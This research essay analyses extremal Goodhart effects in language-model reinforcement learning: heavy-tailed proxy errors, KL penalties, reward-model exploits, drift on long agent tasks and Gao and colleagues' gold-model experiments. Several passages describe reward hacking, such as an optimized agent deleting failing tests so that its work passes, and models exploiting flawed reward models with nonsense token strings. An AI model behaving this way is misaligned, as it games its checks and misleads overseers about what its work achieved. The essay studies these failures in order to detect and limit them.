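The proof uses a high threshold t, raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t and scaling everything else down. Those outputs score more than t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/Q(U > t)). For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For instance, if the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, raising the mean by at least 10 takes about 0.15 nats with t at 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats with t at a million.

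If Q is light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits how far the mean can move. Kwa and colleagues combine the two results to show that when the true value is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model can have an arbitrarily high proxy score, while its true value is at most negligibly above the base model's. This doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

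The reassuring result for light tails does require independence. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then gradually removing the KL penalty raises the true value of the optimal policy without limit. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This factor splits into one part for V and one for X, and because the error is independent, the policy selects for V just as if V were the target.

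### A one-in-a-million error

The same thing can happen with a proxy whose errors are bounded. Suppose one in every million of a base model's outputs has an error of +100, while the rest have errors within a few points of zero. A tester who draws 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of seeing one of these large errors. If the tester initially put the probability that such outputs exist at 50%, finding none would lower it only to 49.7%.

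The usual summary statistics would not reveal the rare output either, because the centre of a distribution gives little information about its tail. The rare output adds 0.0001 to the average error and, if the other errors have a variance of 1, raises the variance to 1.01.

| Policy | KL from the base model, in nats | Chance of the +100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Trained to produce it 1% of the time | 0.08 | 1% |
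| Trained to produce it 10% of the time | 1.06 | 10% |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| Best-of-a-million | 12.8 | 63% |

A policy with a small KL divergence from the base model can still be unsafe. The policy at 1.06 nats makes the error a thousand times as often as best-of-100, even though best-of-100 has more than three times the KL divergence. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the policy's outputs. Training has made the rare output 100,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, and only a tenth of the policy's outputs contribute that much to the average.

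Training would not necessarily find this policy. To learn to produce the rare output, it must first come across that output or one similar enough to lead there, and plain sampling would take around a million draws. A weak optimizer is protected here by its limited search, not by its small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues make a similar concession about their theorems, which show that bad low-KL policies exist. The policy that a real training run reaches depends on its dynamics.

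If training does find the optimal policy, the change can be abrupt. Suppose the ordinary outputs have standard normal scores, the rare one has a score of 100, and the penalty subtracts β points of score per nat. The optimal policy then produces the rare output 0.015% of the time at β = 20, about 2% at β = 10 and 61% at β = 7. Over that range, the average score of the ordinary outputs rises by less than a tenth of a point, so a developer who relaxed the penalty in small steps would get little warning from those scores.

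Other measures of distance do register the change. The *Rényi divergence* of order 2 takes the logarithm after averaging the probability ratio, so a huge increase in a rare output's probability counts for much more. By this measure, the policy that errs a tenth of the time is 9.2 nats from the base model, while best-of-100 is only 3.9. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 also limits the rise in the proxy score, for a broad family of tails that includes many heavy ones. They also trained a small language model on scores they had artificially made heavy-tailed. The rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under a Rényi penalty.

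### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it. Without independence, light tails no longer guarantee a good outcome.

If the errors in the earlier example of right and wrong answers are all normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, an answer that scores 2 has a two-in-three chance of being right. The chance falls to 45% at a score of 3, which is worse than picking at random, and to below one in a thousand at a score of 6. It falls because high scores require large errors, which are more common among wrong answers.

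Gui and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are normally distributed but vary more at some levels of true value than at others, best-of-n converges on the level with the most variable error. If that level is below average, strong selection does worse than no selection. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs of outputs correctly.

Making a proxy more accurate can even remove the benefit of strong selection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal. The error is also normal, with a larger variance, but only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range there is no error at all. If the same error applied everywhere, selection would raise the true value without limit. As it is, selecting hard enough almost always picks outputs whose true value is at most 1, because only those have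 errors large enough to win. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average as 0. It is actually 1, but their point stands.)

Testers could detect this kind of dependence with a weak optimizer, at modest scores, by comparing how widely the proxy's scores vary among outputs they know to be good and among outputs they know to be bad. A wider spread among the bad outputs is a warning, even when selection still appears to work.

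*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also drops the independence assumption. In the benign form, the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises, though by less. In the weak form, further optimization stops helping, and in the strong form it does damage. When the goal and the error are both normal, the result is benign even if they depend on each other. But in an example with an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error that depends on it, the strong form appears, and the damage is worse when the error's tail is less heavy.

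An observer could tell these forms apart by measuring whether the true goal still rises with the score among the highest-scoring outputs. In the jointly normal case, the slope is the same everywhere, so a weak optimizer can measure it as well as a strong one. In the other cases, the slope changes with the score, so a measurement at modest scores may not hold at higher ones.

### How far ahead a clean curve can see

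Best-of-n selects from further into the tail as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the average true value after best-of-n differs by at most nδ times the range of true values. A defect in the top millionth of scores can therefore change the average result of best-of-100 by at most 0.01% of that range, and it remains practically undetectable until n approaches a million.

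They conclude that no finite best-of-n curve can rule out a fall at larger n. For any such curve, there is another proxy whose curve matches it as closely as you like over the same range of n but loses all the benefit of selection at larger n.

This is possible but not inevitable, since the effects of some tails appear early. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors with different degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail, and selected from up to 512 draws. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, the true value rose and then fell within that range, whatever the correlation between proxy and goal. With 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

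I think this is quite useful for interpreting a record with no failures. If the true value keeps improving up to best-of-512, that is good evidence against a smooth, very heavy tail, whose effects would have been visible by then, but hardly any evidence against an isolated defect like the one-in-a-million error, which has no effect until the optimizer reaches it.

Gui and colleagues recommend examining the tail's shape by plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above each level. If error is independent, as they assume, the plot keeps getting steeper for a normal tail, approaches a straight line for an exponential one and flattens for a heavy one. This provides more information from a given sample than waiting for a downturn. But adding a heavy-tailed component to one output in a million would leave the plot from 10,000 outputs almost unchanged.

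### Tests on real reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. They also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 shorter sequences for Starling to score. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

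Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in average score. This is nearly the opposite of the one-in-a-million example, where a small shift produced a large gain.

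These results favour light tails, but Kwa and colleagues measured the scores and not the errors, although light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. Kwa and colleagues note a conflict with Gao and colleagues, who had found that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowers the true score, which light-tailed, independent error should have prevented. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the errors depend on the true value.

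Two later tests suggest that it was a mistake to rely on the shape of the score distribution. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also trained a language model to exploit one using strings of tokens that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, these scores had a noticeably heavier upper tail. The tail measured on ordinary outputs may therefore differ from the tail of the outputs an optimizer finds.

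In the other test, Gui and colleagues compared scores with actual correctness for 13 reward models on five tasks (65 combinations), using 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. In six combinations, all on the same programming task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. One of the six reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the family in which Kwa and colleagues had found light tails. With this model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the proportion of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

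Gui and colleagues then checked which statistics could predict where limiting n would help. The spread of scores in the tail, which can be measured without knowing which answers are correct, did no better than chance. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well, and so did ranking accuracy over all the answers. The ranking result counts against a strong reading of the lesson about centres and tails, because it suggests that in practice a proxy that fails at the top often has visible faults in the middle too, at least for failures that appear within 32 draws.

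Averages can hide differences between models and between prompts. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared 21 open-weight language models and found 58 pairs with similar accuracy but significantly different rates of severe errors. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) models the tail of a reward model's scores separately for each prompt. If tails do vary by prompt, scores pooled across thousands of prompts may look light-tailed even though a few prompts have heavy tails.

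### Harm from what the proxy leaves out

In the models discussed so far, a bad tail comes from scoring errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a proxy that perfectly measures some of the attributes people care about and omits the rest. All of these attributes compete for limited resources.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so the true value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the true value drops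 to 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimizing a proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further in exchange for something the proxy counts. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the outcome to be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, for any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good must form a bounded set, so that unlimited gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another. The omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough.

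In this example, even weak optimization produces a warning sign. When revenue and engagement have each risen from 1 to 3, the true value has risen from 16 to 18.8, but diversity and well-being have each fallen from 7 to 6.4. Someone who measured those two separately would see the tradeoff long before the true value began to fall. This warning depends on resources already being scarce. A system that starts out wasteful can at first improve the proxy without reducing the omitted attributes, so the lack of an early decline in them would show only that there was waste to remove.

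### Stopping before the turn

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues study agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, where the true reward can be calculated exactly. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which reward increases fastest. The proxy is better when the angle between its direction and the true reward's is smaller.

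Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this first stretch raises the true reward. When the path meets a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Early improvement is therefore certain whether or not the true reward falls later, so an observer can't use it to predict a fall.

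The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That rate depends on how they generated the worlds and the rewards, and there is no obvious way to apply it to language models. Still, it shows that a fall is far from inevitable, even with imperfect proxies and full optimization.

They also derive a rule for stopping in time, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. With θ at 30 degrees, it stops when progress has slowed to half of the maximum. If the limit is correct, the rule provably avoids any fall in true reward, and it did so in all of their experiments. The rule is conservative, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than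 θ, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

A weak agent can measure how fast its own progress is slowing, since this involves only the proxy. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is harder to measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, but the angle depends on the rewards in every state the agent could reach, including those a weak agent has never visited.

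## What keeps current agents close to familiar behaviour

Weak agents may behave well because they stay in the region where their proxies work, and three things could be keeping them there. Language models begin reward training with strong habits from human text, developers often use a KL penalty to preserve those habits, and until recently agents' tasks were too short for small departures to add up. The more these restraints explain weak agents' good behaviour, the weaker that behaviour is as evidence about systems without them.

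### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain how a KL penalty preserves what a model learned in pretraining. Training with the penalty maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ base model),

where β is the price of each nat. The policy that does best gives an output x the probability

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

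where π₀ is the base model, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The proof is short. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are the same. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

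Suppose the base model is a trillion times less likely to write some absurd answer than an ordinary one. For the optimal policy to write both equally often, the absurd answer must score higher by β · ln(10¹²), or about 27.6β.

| β | Lead in score the absurd answer needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0028 |

If scores vary by a few points, a β of 1 practically rules out the absurd answer, while a β of 0.001 barely discourages it. The prior makes a behaviour rare only if it was rare in the base model. Human text contains plenty of lying and cheating, so a model can misbehave in familiar ways with little KL divergence from the base model.

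Developers who train models on mathematics and code often use a pass/fail reward, which has no extreme scores. Under the formula, two passing answers stay as likely relative to each other as they were in the base model. Suppose a base model fixes a bug properly in 5% of attempts and deletes the failing test in 0.1%. After strong optimization, proper fixes still outnumber deletions by 50 to 1. But if the base model finds the proper fix for a harder bug only once in 100,000 attempts and deletes the test as often as before, the optimized model deletes the test 99% of the time.

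Selecting for answers that pass every time takes about 3 nats on the easier bug and 7 on the harder one. Deleting a test is reward hacking, but the same calculation applies to any strange answer that happens to pass. The prior is best at keeping such answers rare where the base model already succeeds fairly often, so an agent that avoids them on easy tasks may not avoid them on hard ones.

### Whether training adds abilities or reweights them

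If reinforcement learning only reweights answers that the base model already gives, the trained model's behaviour should stay fairly familiar. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one of their training runs, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

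Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and it gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found, after checking only two problems, that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give.

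Training can raise a success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% while changing the agent's distribution of answers very little, by as little as 0.06 nats of KL divergence per answer. This minimum assumes that all problems are equally hard and that training changes only how often the answers are right, so real training runs will change the distribution more.

Work from late 2026 mostly agrees with this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. At tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing answers within the limit. At looser limits, it came mainly from more often correctly answering problems the starting model could already solve. Newly solved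 problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up when he resampled or read the answers.

Longer training may move models further from familiar behaviour. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prolonged run at NVIDIA in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the starting model had often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, and the trained model made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's related ProRL work found lasting gains in the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult tasks, and plateaus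 on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the clearest example of a large movement away from familiar behaviour. They wrote puzzles in a newly invented programming language, and a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Pass/fail training failed because it learns from differences between attempts, and every attempt scored zero. They then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases its program passed. The model's score on this proxy soon stopped improving, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but the model now had a better starting point for pass/fail training. During that training, it solved less than 1% of the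 puzzles for about 450 steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them.

We can estimate how far this model moved from its original behaviour. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 4,300 on its original success rate. Raising that rate to nearly 100% requires a shift of roughly 8 nats or more per puzzle, over a hundred times the minimum for the gain that Yue and colleagues measured.

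Agents that use tools may also gain new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. When questions with two independent searches are included, the trained model gained ten and lost two, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about 4% of the time. On mathematics, which the training did not include, it gained three problems and lost three.

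*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new ones near the edge of its competence. Most of these results fit that view, but it is only moderately reassuring about extremal Goodhart. Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve but not how strange its answers are, and an answer that never appears in 256 attempts may just be rare. Yue and colleagues' runs drew eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. A thousand such steps would draw about a million answers, enough for a good chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit that works on any prompt, and training could then reinforce it.

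Developers are also not trying to preserve this closeness to the base model. Yue and colleagues treat it as a shortcoming and call for training methods that overcome it. Sun and colleagues' partial rewards are one such method.

### A bias towards nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning can stay near the base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robotics task. They compared reinforcement learning, using a pass/fail reward and no explicit KL penalty, with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Both methods could improve performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities almost intact, while fine-tuning damaged them.

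Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour because it can only reinforce answers that the current model produces, whereas outside examples may pull the model toward any behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with four training methods. The two that used the model's own outputs reached the same performance as the two that used outside data, with much less KL divergence from the original model. This held whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers.

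They also prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of training converges on the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass. The proof requires a pass/fail reward and a convex family of policies, which roughly means that mixing two available policies gives another available one. The proof doesn't cover a reward model whose scores can keep rising. If the closest policy that always passes does so by deleting tests, the bias towards close policies leads to deleting tests.

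KL divergence predicted how much the models forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. But the version that predicted best averages over the *base model's* outputs. The earlier policy that makes a one-in-a-million error a tenth of the time has a divergence of 1.06 nats averaged over its own outputs, but only 0.1 nats averaged over the base model's, because the base model almost never produces the error. A model may therefore forget very little and still have learned a seriously harmful new behaviour.

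Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has tested the relationship at the scale of the leading models.

### How many recipes still use a KL penalty

The KL penalty is still important for models trained on human preferences. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert calls it the main practical tool against overoptimization. Many developers have dropped or loosened the penalty for reasoning models trained on checkable answers.

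Liu and colleagues list four projects that argued for removing the penalty: DAPO (an open-source training system published in 2025), VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's reasoning models. The argument was that a model learning to reason at length will naturally move away from its base model. Yue and colleagues followed DAPO in removing the penalty to avoid constraining learning.

| Work | What the model learned | KL penalty |
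|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics | Removed |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Mathematics, science, tool use, robotics | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, following instructions | β = 0.0001, with resets |
| Zhai and colleagues | Answering questions with a search tool | Kept |

Liu and colleagues kept a very small penalty on distance from the reference model, because it made training more stable. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1, and a whole answer could move 100 nats from the reference for a penalty of 0.01. Even so, the penalty gradually came to dominate the training objective and slow learning. They therefore reset the reference from time to time, so that the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original one.

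Resets allow the total drift to keep growing. If each stage of training converges, the optimal policy after i stages is the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets worked better than weakening the penalty on that schedule, and suggests that each reset keeps the model close to a good region it has already found. Resets may therefore be a sensible way to train, but they don't keep a model close to human text.

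Even without the penalty, training is limited because it moves in small steps from the model's own outputs and developers eventually stop it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at the same KL. Developers also fix problems during training. Liu and colleagues added a penalty when their model began repeating itself without ending its answers, and they reset the run when its programming scores suddenly fell. Such repairs may partly explain why a finished model behaves well.

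These recipes show that the penalty can't be the only explanation for clean behaviour in reasoning models. They are weaker evidence about the most capable agents of late 2026, because they come from open research, mostly from 2025 and on much smaller models. The evidence is also confounded, because developers dropped the penalty mainly where they had replaced learned reward models with automatic checks of the answer. Liu and colleagues regard these checks as much harder to exploit, so good behaviour without a penalty may be due to a better proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that even these checks leave gaps, because they test only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

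### Small divergences add up

KL divergence accumulates over a sequence. If a model writes T tokens (words or pieces of words), the total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token:

KL(whole sequence) = KL(token 1) + KL(token 2) + … + KL(token T),

where each term is an average over the earlier tokens that the trained model might have written. At 0.01 nats per token, a model diverges by 1 nat over 100 tokens, 100 nats over 10,000 and 10,000 nats over a million. One nat is mild selection. To reach 100 nats with best-of-n, someone would need more than 10⁴³ draws.

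A large total drift can overstate how hard training has pushed on the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that a model can drift in ways that don't affect its score, such as writing slightly shorter sentences.

The average per token can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent can delete a failing test at one point in a task, and training raises the chance that it does so from 1% to 50%. That change takes about 1.6 nats, but over a task of 10,000 tokens it adds only 0.00016 nats per token, which a developer watching the average would probably miss.

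How tightly a KL penalty constrains an agent on long tasks depends on whether the developer applies it to the whole sequence or averages it over tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty on the whole sequence limits the optimal policy's divergence to 1/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. At β = 0.0001 the limit is 10,000 nats, which is an average of more than one nat per token for an answer of 8,000 tokens but only 0.01 for a task of a million. If the developer averages the penalty over tokens, the limit on total divergence grows in proportion to the length of the task.

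Long tasks can also lead an agent into unfamiliar situations through a series of familiar steps. Zhai and colleagues' two-step questions are a harmless example. To look up the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first identify the director, so repeated attempts with only one search each can't replace the missing step. An agent that works for days can similarly reach files, permissions and half-finished projects that hardly appear in its training. The base model's habits are a weaker guide there, even if no single action on the way looked odd. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading somewhere unfamiliar, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000.

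### How long agents can now work

The evaluation group METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the agent completes with 50% probability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year.

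The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved most of METR's tasks, so few were left to show its limit. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the longest tasks take humans.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going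 from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

A time horizon doesn't measure optimization strength, because a 12-hour task may consist of ordinary programming that puts hardly any pressure on a flawed score. But over a longer horizon, divergence has more steps in which to build up, and the agent has more ways to affect its score. Short tasks restrained earlier agents, but this restraint is disappearing quickly because developers want agents that can do longer work.

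### What a clean result is worth without the restraint

A restraint makes a clean result weaker evidence by lowering the test's reach, the chance that the agent would enter a destructive tail if one existed. Suppose a KL penalty limits the reach to 5%, so that a clean result hardly changes a 50% probability that such a tail exists. If removing the penalty raises the reach to 40%, a clean result lowers that probability to 37.5%. But if the base model's tendencies alone would have kept the agent away from the tail, removing the penalty might raise the reach only to 6%, and a clean result would still leave the probability at 48.5%.

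The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much further the agent went once the restraint was gone. Yue and colleagues trained one model with a penalty of β = 0.001 and another without a penalty, and the two had similar success rates on single attempts. Removing the penalty seems to have added little optimization strength as measured by the score, so good behaviour in the unpenalized model would be only slightly better evidence than good behaviour in the penalized one. Sun and colleagues' model moved much further from its starting point. If a model moved that far while optimizing an imperfect proxy and still did well on the true goal, that would be considerably stronger evidence.

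The comparison only works if the type of proxy stays the same. If a model behaves well without a penalty when a program checks its answers, that is little evidence that a model optimizing a learned reward model would also behave well without the penalty.

Developers are already removing one restraint, short time horizons, so evidence should accumulate as agents take on longer tasks. Finding no extremal Goodhart on 12-hour tasks should count for more than finding none on 12-minute tasks, provided someone checks the work against the true goal and not just the score. That check takes more work as the tasks get longer.

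## Experiments that increase optimization against a fixed proxy

Researchers can deliberately increase optimization against a fixed proxy and measure the true goal separately at each level. They then know how much optimization they have tested. They can also check whether the results at low levels would have predicted the results at high levels, which people assume when they treat the absence of extremal Goodhart in weak agents as reassurance about stronger ones.

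### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in place of the human. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this *gold* model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

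The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set that model's average gold score to zero. Two simple curves then fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The first coefficient, α, sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, except that under reinforcement learning a single α worked for every proxy and only β shrank as the proxies grew. In that case, larger proxies gave much the same early gain for a given d but could be optimized further before the curve turned down.

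Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise could not have made the gold score fall. They think the optimized answers drifted outside the range of the proxy's training data. But they inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not test it separately. The dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues describe could also make the gold score fall.

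The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and a single question can give almost no information about the general trend. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, while the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

### A prediction that held

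Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the curve. This is direct evidence that extrapolation from weaker to stronger optimization can work. If the proxy had broken down abruptly between 6 and 10 nats, the prediction would have failed.

The number of draws grew sixtyfold, but d grew only 30%, from about 2.4 to 3.2. The prediction also depended on having the gold score for the first 1,000 draws. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't estimate β. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory curve even for the proxy score, which climbed faster at high KL than their fits implied.

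With or without the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At the same KL, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a model's good behavior under a penalty is evidence about the distance it actually moved, and the penalty helps only by limiting that distance.

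Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests that greater capability alone doesn't make a model exploit a proxy more severely. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that none of their models could manipulate the proxy deliberately. Once models can, they say, adversarial Goodhart may cause phase transitions that break the trend.

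Developers can also delay the fall by collecting fresh preferences and retraining the proxy as the model changes. Suppose they do this k times at equal intervals, that α and β stay the same each time, and that the distances d add up. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak then comes at k times the distance d, and so at k² times the KL. If a developer keeps retraining the proxy this way and sees no fall, the retraining may be a large part of the reason.

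### How early the turn could be foreseen

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.05, the gold score at d = 1 is 0.95, compared with 1.00 if there were no Goodhart effect. It peaks at d = 10, a KL divergence of 100 nats, and returns to zero at d = 20. In practice, nobody using best-of-n would reach the peak and see the score fall. At 60,000 draws, the gold score is 16% below what it would be without a Goodhart effect, but it is still rising.

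An observer could use that shortfall to predict the peak, but the prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose the observer measures the gold score at d = 1 and d = 2, where the true values are 0.95 and 1.80, and solves for α and β. If the second measurement is 0.04 too high, an error of about 2%, the predicted peak moves from 100 nats to 267. If it is 0.04 too low, the predicted peak is 53 nats.

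Reinforcement learning is even harder to forecast because its peak, at d = exp(α/β − 1), grows exponentially with α/β. Raising α/β from 3 to 4 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20. The table sets α to 1 in both cases.

| d | KL, in nats | Gold score if α/β = 3 | Gold score if α/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.15 | 2.61 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 2.46 (peak) | 3.69 |
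| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 5.02 (peak) |

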